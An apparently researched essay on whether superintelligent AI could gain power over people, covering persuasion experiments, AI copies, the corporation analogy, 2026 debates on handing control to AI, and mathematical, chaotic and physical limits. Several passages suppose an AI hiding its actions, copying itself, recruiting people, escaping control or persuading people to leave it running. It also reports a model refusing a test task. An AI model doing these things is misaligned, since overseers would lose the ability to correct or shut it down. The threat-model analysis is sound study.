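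Chess programs have become much better than people in ordinary games, but for a long time starting without a knight was too large a handicap for them against a strong grandmaster. In 2020 grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 in a match with this handicap, called knight odds. Since then, versions of the program Leela Chess Zero trained to play with a piece missing have beaten grandmasters at knight odds in blitz, in which each side has only a few minutes. Against ordinary club players in blitz, such a program can often win even when it starts without its queen.

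These results show that skill can overcome a large disadvantage, but how large depends on the opponent and the time available. A program that starts without its queen has a lost position and can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, which people do more often when hurried. A careful grandmaster with an extra queen and hours to think should beat any program, however skilled, because the program has no winning move to find.

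Chess leaves out much of what decides other conflicts. Both players see all the pieces, the rules never change, and neither player can call in allies or refuse to play. Some of these differences would help people, and others would help a machine. A government facing a dangerous machine could take its time, ask other countries for help or cut off the electricity. The machine might hide what it was doing, recruit people or make copies of itself. Nobody knows how an advantage in money or soldiers compares with an advantage in chess pieces.

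Some resources, possibly including nuclear weapons, may be as decisive against greater intelligence as an extra queen is in chess. Rendall and colleagues report a disagreement about whether a superintelligence could disarm a country's nuclear forces, for example by finding its submarines or building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers quoted in the same article think a superintelligence would have powers traditionally attributed to gods. The answer depends on how good the countermeasures are, which can't be inferred from chess.

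### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate about superintelligence confuses capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is the ability to change one's environment. A program may be capable of writing a convincing bank transfer, but it has no power over anyone's money unless someone connects it to a bank. They also trace human power to accumulated knowledge and tools, and argue that people are in a sense already superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors, since they can alter the planet's climate.

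The distinction between capability and power affects how people should respond to advanced AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that very capable machines will become powerful, and try to make sure the machines use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they would rather stop capability from turning into power. Engineers already have many ways to do this. They can limit a program to the files it needs, so that software for booking meeting rooms cannot open the payroll. They can also have a system stop automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, as a circuit breaker does.

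Radiology suggests that AI's effects can lag far behind its capabilities for years. In slides for a talk called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. Narayanan says this does not seem to be because anyone has found something radiologists do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

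Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will get far ahead of people who use AI. They acknowledge that people are slow, and that a chess player working with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. But they think speed is irrelevant to most tasks. In the few cases where it is essential, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the rest.

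Grace makes a similar argument but lists some advantages that an independent machine would keep. It might have abilities that nobody can build into a tool, and it could keep track of the final goal at every step. Using its own abilities would also be easier than picking up a tool. A shopper who is quick at mental arithmetic will use it constantly, while one with a calculator may not bother to take it out. But both will do the sum when buying a house. Grace therefore thinks people with tools might perform nearly as well as machines on large, important tasks, even if they fall behind on small, quick ones.

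People can stay close in this way without staying in control. A person who plays every move a chess program suggests will play as well as the program, but the program has chosen all the moves. The person has real control only if they can tell when to overrule the program, or can at least stop and consult someone else.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible both in forecasting events such as elections and in persuading people to act against their own interests. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better at either.

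Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The researchers offered the human experts prizes of up to £1,000.

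| Persuaders | Number of people | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | Choice of issues and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
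| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | Instructions to persuade by giving information | about 13 |

The models were more persuasive than every group of people, though coaching narrowed the gap. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the average for AI. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person, depending on the group.

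The models' advantage came mostly from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the models write at human speed and length, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. Unrestricted models made about 37 factual claims in a conversation, and restricted ones about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far participants changed their minds. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

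The fourth experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while an AI model increased them by 21.3 pence.

These results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded. Giving up part of a pound is a small sacrifice, and they had already objected to an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity willingly. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might persuade people to leave it plugged in, which is a much larger request. But the experiments do count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters in few areas, since it accounted for most of the machines' lead in written persuasion.

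The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the average effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. An AI that people talked to every day might have more lasting influence, but nobody has tested this. The participants were volunteers, and all the conversations were in writing between strangers. People might be more persuasive in person, or with someone who already trusts them.

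Being more persuasive does not necessarily give an AI model any power of its own. In the experiment, the models argued for whatever the researchers told them to. People could not paste AI-generated text into the chat window, but a campaigner who could do so would presumably be about as persuasive as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues expect power to go to whoever has the best models, perhaps organisations that are already rich. It could also go to the companies that supply the models. If both candidates in an election relied on the same model, its maker could influence the result by deciding which positions the model would argue for. Small charities might instead gain most, since they could now afford persuasion as good as their larger rivals'.

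A persuasive AI also needs an audience. The researchers note that messages usually differ much more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. A mediocre advertisement that ten million people see may change more votes than a brilliant conversation with ten people. Money, fame and control of a popular website therefore still matter, even to a very good persuader.

### Forecasting

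There is less evidence against the prediction about forecasting. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an international contest in giving probabilities for upcoming events, an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth, ahead of most human entrants but behind the best. The prediction was about trained people, especially in teams and with simple tools, so an AI would have to beat a team of the best forecasters to refute it. The contest took place more than a year ago, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

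Greater intelligence may give less of an advantage in forecasting than in persuasion, because much of what happens is a matter of chance. If two candidates are equally likely to win an election, no forecaster can do better than say so. Yet a small advantage can be worth a lot to someone who can use it repeatedly. A casino makes money reliably from a slight edge on each spin of a roulette wheel. An investor whose forecasts were slightly better than everyone else's could become very rich, but a government adviser with the same ability would have no influence if ministers ignored the advice.

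### Speed and copies

Most of these comparisons are between one machine and one person, so they leave out how many machines there could be. Companies can copy trained models exactly, so they can add workers within minutes and give each improvement to every copy at once. If one copy learns how a hospital organises its records, the rest do not have to learn it separately.

The cost of running these copies is falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient programs cut the computing cost of a given piece of AI work by at least three-quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If total useful computing kept growing at its recent rate of roughly ten times a year, in a decade people could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today, more than the number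 of people alive.

They present this as an extrapolation and give reasons why it might not happen. More advanced models may need much more computing power, which would use up some of the savings. Cheaper AI would also help both sides in a contest such as cyber-defence. Attackers and defenders could each use a thousand times as many copies without either side gaining an advantage.

Grace argues that the total amount of machine thinking matters more than how clever any one machine is. If all the world's AI systems together were slightly more capable than John von Neumann, they probably could not take over. If they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations, they probably could. What the machines work on also matters. A million copies of an AI system checking invoices for a million different companies are not pursuing a common plan, and little of their work would give them power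 of their own.

More people can't always make up for a lack of ability. Grace imagines grading mathematical problems by difficulty, and supposes that several people can solve level-9 problems but nobody can solve a level-10 problem. Then humanity as a whole can't solve one either, however many people try. The first machine to solve one might be only a little better than the best mathematician, but it would have overtaken all of humanity at that task. At other tasks, such as building a railway, many ordinary workers can easily outdo one genius. Machines that were both numerous and slightly better than the best person would have an advantage at both kinds of task.

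### The comparison with corporations

Grace points out that much of the usual argument for catastrophe from AI would also apply to corporations. Large companies can do many things that no individual can, such as designing and building a passenger jet. They pursue goals, chiefly profit, that differ from what most people want, and it is hard to give them exactly the right ones. Almost any goal also gives them a reason to seek money and influence. Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end human civilisation.

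Grace concludes that the argument must depend on some difference between corporations and machines, and that anyone who uses it should say what that difference is. She suggests the difference could be that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent, that corporations are not intelligent enough to escape control, or that they do not pursue their goals consistently enough.

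Corporations' dependence on people is probably the most important difference between them and machines more intelligent than humans. A company would need many employees to cooperate in doing something monstrous, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell a journalist. Its directors could also go to prison. A company that replaced most of its staff with machines would lose much of this restraint, even if its legal status stayed the same. Corporations also can't copy their best employees, and a company that doubles its staff often spends more of its time on coordination.

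Governments can control companies partly because governments are large organisations too. They have their own lawyers, accountants and police, and can set one company against another. This is some reason to expect that people could govern machines each about as capable as a company, at least if the regulators had similar machines. The reasoning applies less to superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues use the term, because such a system would outperform large organisations, including those meant to regulate it.

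Corporations get much of their influence from legal rights that machines lack, such as the right to own property and to sue. But withholding those rights might not limit a machine's power much, since the machine could still direct a company's money if the human directors approved whatever it proposed.

### Power that people hand over

Machines could gain power because people gave it to them. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems own nothing and most people distrust them, but they are so persuasive that there is a constant risk someone will believe their claims to be an oppressed minority and give them power. More ordinarily, people might hand over control because the machines did the work better. Passengers might let software drive because it had fewer crashes, without any deception or threats.

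Leaders of AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report described their reasoning as an extension of the case for self-driving cars. By this reasoning, once machines were demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let them decide would be irrational or even unethical.

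Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give instructions to humans. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

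Leaders of rival companies opposed the view that Mills described, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future". Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

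Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a dictator could decide things more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government. He opposes letting AI govern society, but thought it was often desirable to let AI complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said that society might still need to slow or stop some uses, including those that eliminate too many jobs or let AI develop its successors without enough supervision.

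Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

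Both sides publicly reject government by AI, and both sell systems that do more and more work without help. They still dispute how much people can delegate before they have handed over control. Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination, but less clear for a judge who signs whatever decisions an AI drafts, or a minister who approves a budget that nobody in the department can check. Each draft is a task, but if the human never changes one, the machine is in effect governing. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even if nobody has formally replaced their governments.

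Some people in the industry think a handover will happen whether or not anyone wants it. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he urged the audience at a Harvard lecture to reject it. He said that people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and stated that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

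Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage reckless delegation, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. But they acknowledge that requiring a person to approve every decision rarely works. Either the reviewer approves decisions without scrutiny, or the company loses customers to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, continuous monitoring and actions that people can reverse.

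The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, will determine how fast AI is adopted. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent threats for some hours. Grok's owner briefly withdrew it, and people went on relying on it for facts after it returned. Millions of people already ask chatbots which medical treatment to choose, even though a hospital may spend years testing a program before letting it make that choice.

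How much power people give up also depends on whether they can take it back. A city that lets an AI system run its traffic lights can return to human control within days if it still employs engineers who know how the lights work. If those engineers have all retired and nobody has trained replacements, the city may have to keep the system even if it no longer wants it.

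## Limits that greater intelligence does not remove

A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful ten-year-old, because two players who make no mistakes always draw. The game has no *headroom*, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. However intelligent a machine is, it can outdo people only where headroom exists, and even then it may have to wait for physical processes that are slower than its thinking.

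### Tasks with little headroom and tasks with much

Grace sorts tasks by how much room they leave for improvement. Some leave little room because people are already close to the best possible result, as with reliably solving a Rubik's cube. Others leave little because people already get most of the value. Grace suggests that forks are about 95 per cent as good as they can be, so a machine might improve them faster than human designers do, but it could not make one twice as good. Some very difficult tasks also leave little room, because further improvement soon takes more resources than anyone could supply.

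Contests leave more room for useful improvement, because being better than the opponent helps however good the opponent is. Persuasion and forecasting are partly contests. But if both sides improve, both may end up no better off. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, with the courts reaching much the same verdicts as before.

There is also plenty of room for improvement in work that takes a long time only because people think slowly, such as checking a company's accounts, and in work that people do by clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, someone could have guessed that machines would beat people at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. Grace notices that she thinks about economies with intuitions meant for water, and a mind with better methods might do much better at economics too.

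She guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of room for improvement, though she considers the question open. For most tasks, nobody knows the best possible performance, but mathematicians and weather scientists have worked out limits for a few.

### Mathematical limits

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including whenever they run an AI model. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81. The smallest power that any method can approach is called the *exponent* of matrix multiplication. It cannot be below 2, because every method has to produce the n² entries of the answer. By 2024 researchers had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.371. Alman and Li (2026) note that 2 was still the only known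 lower limit, and that many people conjectured that the exponent was exactly 2.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released two AI-generated proofs that together put the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, or 2.25. The first, released on 2 October, shows that the exponent is at most 9/4. Several mathematicians soon proved the same result in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the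 network would be smaller than another proof allows, so the faster method cannot exist.

Multiplying two grids of numbers, each with 10,000 rows and columns, takes a trillion multiplications by the school method. Leaving aside constant factors, an exponent of 2.371 reduces this to about 3 billion, and an exponent of 2.25 to 1 billion. If the exponent had been 2, as many expected, 100 million might have been enough. The proof also gives a minimum for each size of grid. For this size it is about 500 million multiplications or divisions, not counting additions, and even a machine far more intelligent than the one that found the proof would need at least that many.

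The limit is strict but narrow. It restricts the number of operations, not how quickly a chip performs each one or how many chips work at once. It applies only to methods that work for any two matrices, and multiplying a matrix that is mostly zeros can take far fewer steps. An engineer might also find a way to solve the original problem without multiplying matrices. Maier expects the result to make no difference to practical computing, because it describes how the work grows as the matrices become very large.

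Most proofs that a problem is hard are even less restrictive, because they concern the worst case. They show that no method can solve every example quickly and exactly, but a method might still solve most examples quickly, or get close to the best answer. Genewein and colleagues conclude that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching more possible games than any computer could examine. Yet programs that search only a tiny fraction of those games easily beat every human. Similarly, a delivery company does not need the shortest possible route through a thousand addresses if it can quickly find one that is 2 per cent longer.

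To show that a superintelligence could not do something useful, someone would have to prove that good approximations are impossible too. The DeepMind researchers say that theorists know much less about the limits of approximation. For many problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximation can be by finding one and running it.

Some problems are hard in nearly every case. A password of 20 random characters has no pattern for a clever guesser to exploit, and trying every possibility at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10^20 years. But tricking the owner into typing the password on a fake website would be much easier, so even a problem with no shortcut protects only people who cannot be tricked into giving away the answer.

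### Chaos

Weather is hard to predict because it is *chaotic*, which means that small errors in measuring it today grow into large errors later. If errors double at a steady rate, the length of a useful forecast is:

T = d × log₂(E/e)

- T is how far ahead the forecast is useful.
- d is the time an error takes to double.
- e is the error in the first measurement, and E is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful.
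- log₂ counts how many doublings lead from e to E.

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error passes 6.4 degrees. The error reaches 6.4 degrees after six doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. Instruments 1,000 times as accurate would add only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. The forecast would then last about 32 days, and adding another 20 would require another thousandfold improvement in accuracy. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for chaotic systems in general.

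A 1966 study estimated that errors in forecasts of large weather patterns double in five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the common belief in a two-week limit on forecasting to that figure. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds shorter doubling times, about 1.5 to 2.3 days, in AI weather models.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the formula implies, because small errors grow faster than large ones. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), errors in structures the size of a thunderstorm double within minutes and then spread to larger patterns. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from regional weather to national weather, half a day to reach the regional scale from the scale below, a quarter of a day for the step before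 that, and so on. However small the original error is, it affects national weather within two days, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Better measurement therefore eventually adds almost nothing to how far ahead the weather can be forecast. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) calls this stricter kind of unpredictability "the real butterfly effect".

Today's weather forecasts have not reached the limit. AI models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and cost far less to run. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that its AI model's forecasts were useful for about nine days. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that reducing errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other studies they cite put the limit at 17 days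 outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Vonich and Hakim think even these limits may be too low. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from the standard estimate of the atmosphere at 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting estimate slightly and ran the model again, many times over. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of 61 dates, with adjustments based on 32 days of weather, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and still had some skill at 33 days.

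The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the weather for about a month from some starting points. But the researchers found those starting points by looking at what happened next, which no forecaster can do. When they gave the same starting points to a different AI model, its error fell by 21 per cent at most. Many of the adjustments to the starting points were therefore probably making up for flaws in GraphCast. The researchers leave open whether anyone could find such starting points in time to use them.

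AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the models do not reproduce the butterfly effect, because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest changes. The models learn how small-scale weather usually affects large patterns, but not how quickly small-scale errors grow. One version of the Pangu-Weather model, which forecasts in one-day steps, gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In a version that uses one-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, as they do in the real atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

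Arguments that something is impossible can also be wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10^30 years of records, but AI models now do it well with about 40 years.

Even a firm limit on daily forecasts would leave other things predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Delhi on a given afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be wetter there than January. *Why is Seasonal Climate Predictable Beyond the Limit of Deterministic Predictability* (2026) examines how forecasts of rainfall averaged over several months can be possible beyond the limit for daily weather. People can also prepare for events they cannot predict. Engineers can build drains without knowing when the next flood will come, and more intelligent engineers might build better ones.

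### Waiting for the physical world

Many projects involve waiting that thought cannot directly shorten. Concrete has to set, crops have to grow, and patients have to take a drug for long enough to show whether it works. Genewein and colleagues describe this as the limit of real time, which applies whenever people cannot simulate an experiment accurately enough. Building things also takes time, energy and materials.

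A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let f be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and s the number of times faster a machine thinks. If the project used to take one unit of time, the waiting still takes 1 − f and the thinking now takes f/s. The whole project therefore becomes faster by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

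| Speed of thought | Project with 30% thinking | Project with 90% thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.18 times | 1.82 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.37 times | 5.26 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.42 times | 9.17 times |
| Instant | 1.43 times | 10 times |

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop. Scientists spend three of those years choosing a target, designing the molecule and studying results, and seven waiting for laboratory tests and patients. A machine that thought ten times as fast as the scientists would cut the total to 7.3 years. Any further increase in speed would save less than four months, because the seven years of waiting would remain.

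Suppose a software project takes nine months of designing and writing code and one month of waiting for tests and users' reactions. If the thinking were instant, the project would take one month. Grace similarly expects AI to make science extremely fast only where thinking was the main cause of delay, and gives medicine as an example of a field where it was not.

The same delay could affect basic discoveries. A machine might quickly propose many new laws of physics, but someone would still have to test them to find out which were true. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions and moving heavy objects take a certain time however quickly a machine thinks. After the experiments, slow adoption by companies could add further delay.

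### Better experiments, simulations and many at once

The formula assumes that the time spent waiting stays the same, but a more intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments. Similarly, parts take equally long to arrive for any mechanic, but a good one listens to the engine and orders one part, while a poor one keeps ordering and waiting for parts until the noise stops.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI research. It used eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, in which the best possible score was far above what experts could achieve. A human expert or AI model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, but the same AI coding agent wrote and ran the code for every attempt, so that a good programmer would not be mistaken for a good experimenter. Each attempt could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours. The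 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the researchers paid them to read up on the subject first. At least two experts tried each task, and only the best attempt counted.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which refused one of the tasks, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, equivalent to reaching in about 17 hours a result that took the best expert 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead, but by an uncertain amount. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

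Part of the skill is knowing what an experiment will show without running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score would be the same as last time and making the best possible prediction. Even the best possible prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the same experiment gave different scores when the researchers repeated it. In another test, they made an older Claude model keep thinking while its experiments ran. The model began to write down predictions and decide in advance when to abandon an experiment. Its efficiency appeared to rise by 38 per cent, though the gain could have been due to chance.

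If an AI system were 2.3 times as efficient with drug experiments, the seven years of waiting in the earlier example would shrink to about three. With instant thought as well, the whole project would be about 3.3 times as fast, instead of 1.43 times. But nobody has shown that the skill carries over to drug experiments. Scoring a result in TasteVal usually took less than ten minutes, whereas a drug trial may take years to give one answer. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although the size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few tasks.

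The models also had weaknesses that could matter more when experiments are slow. The best human experts checked how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. Mistaking chance variation for an improvement wastes a few hours in TasteVal, but in medicine it could send a useless drug into a long trial. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so the models' lead came from choosing and combining known ideas well.

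Simulation can replace some experiments. An engineer can crash a simulated car a thousand times in an afternoon and then crash one real car to check the result. This works because engineers already understand how metal bends. Nobody understands the human body nearly as well, so a simulated patient may react to a new drug in ways a real one would not. Genewein and colleagues also list economies and societies as difficult to simulate accurately. Faster computers would help, but people would still need measurements from real patients or economies to find out where the simulation was wrong.

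Running many experiments at once saves time if they do not depend on one another. A baker with a hundred ovens can test a hundred recipes in an hour, but if each recipe builds on the result of the last, the other 99 ovens are no help. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly distinguish between a longer run, which allows more rounds of learning, and a larger cluster of computers, which allows more experiments in each round. Their test measured only efficiency in a single sequence of experiments, so it may understate what AI could do with thousands of chips.

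Drug trials can benefit in the same limited way. A trial that must record 200 heart attacks to compare two pills will finish sooner if more patients take part, but looking for side effects that appear after five years will take five years, whether the trial has a thousand patients or a million. Adding patients also costs more and requires more doctors, so a machine can do it only if it or its owner can pay.

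### How far the limits lie above people

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving at or near the human level, especially if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They also stress that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". These views are compatible. The speed of light limits how quickly any mind can send a signal, but signals in human brains travel far more slowly than that. Human brains evolved to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy a body can spare, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best possible mind had the same constraints.

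This is a good reason to expect room for improvement in intelligence overall, but not in every task. After half a century of work, people's best exponent for matrix multiplication was already fairly close to the limit, and the AI result closed the gap. In weather forecasting, the usual estimates of the limit would allow forecasts perhaps twice as many days ahead as today's. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their list of limits is little help in judging whether particular achievements are possible, such as curing ageing or restoring the climate of 1750. Whether a superintelligence could do these things depends on facts about cells and oceans that nobody yet knows.

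A machine could transform the world by being much better than people at designing batteries, writing software or running companies, even if it forecast the weather no better than they do. Where progress depends on slow experiments, the delay limits how soon results arrive more than how many arrive. If a new drug needs seven years of trials, even a superintelligence might have no new drug ready for seven years. But with enough laboratories and volunteers, it could test a thousand drugs during those years, and doctors might then receive more new treatments in one year than they now do in ten.

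## Whether machines improving machines would speed up change

Unlike a better battery, a better machine might make its successor easier to design, because it can take over the designing from the machine that designed it. If each generation produced the next one sooner, or made a larger improvement, change could keep speeding up, and people would have less and less time to adjust.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's

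Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer too, so it can design one that is better still, and so on.

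The steps in Good's argument show only that each machine can improve on the last, not by how much. They therefore don't establish that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as he thought. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would ever be 22 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues likewise point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Good's conclusion may fail if ideas become harder to find or something else holds up the process.

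The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity* (2010):

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as humans.
2. If there is, there will later be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will later be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI of this last kind.

Chalmers added to each premise the condition that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents it. The third premise depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design one that is 10 per cent better, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as good as the original.

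Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argued that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example may show the value of a particular skill. He also objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. The second objection is more damaging, because a single case from the 1930s can't show that improvements will stay as large after dozens of generations.

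### A growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on whether improvements shrink:

dI/dt = c × I^k

- I is the machines' ability, starting at 1.
- dI/dt is how fast their ability is rising.
- c sets the pace at the start. Here it is 0.1 a year, so ability first grows at 10 per cent a year.
- k is how strongly the machines' present ability affects the speed of further improvement.

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
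|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

When k is below 1, better machines still speed up research, but not by enough to keep the growth rate from falling. With k at 0.5, growth slows from 10 per cent a year to less than 7 per cent after ten years. When k is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. When k is above 1, the growth rate rises. With k at 2, the first doubling takes five years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Any value above 1 eventually has the same result, although with k at 1.1 it would take a hundred years.

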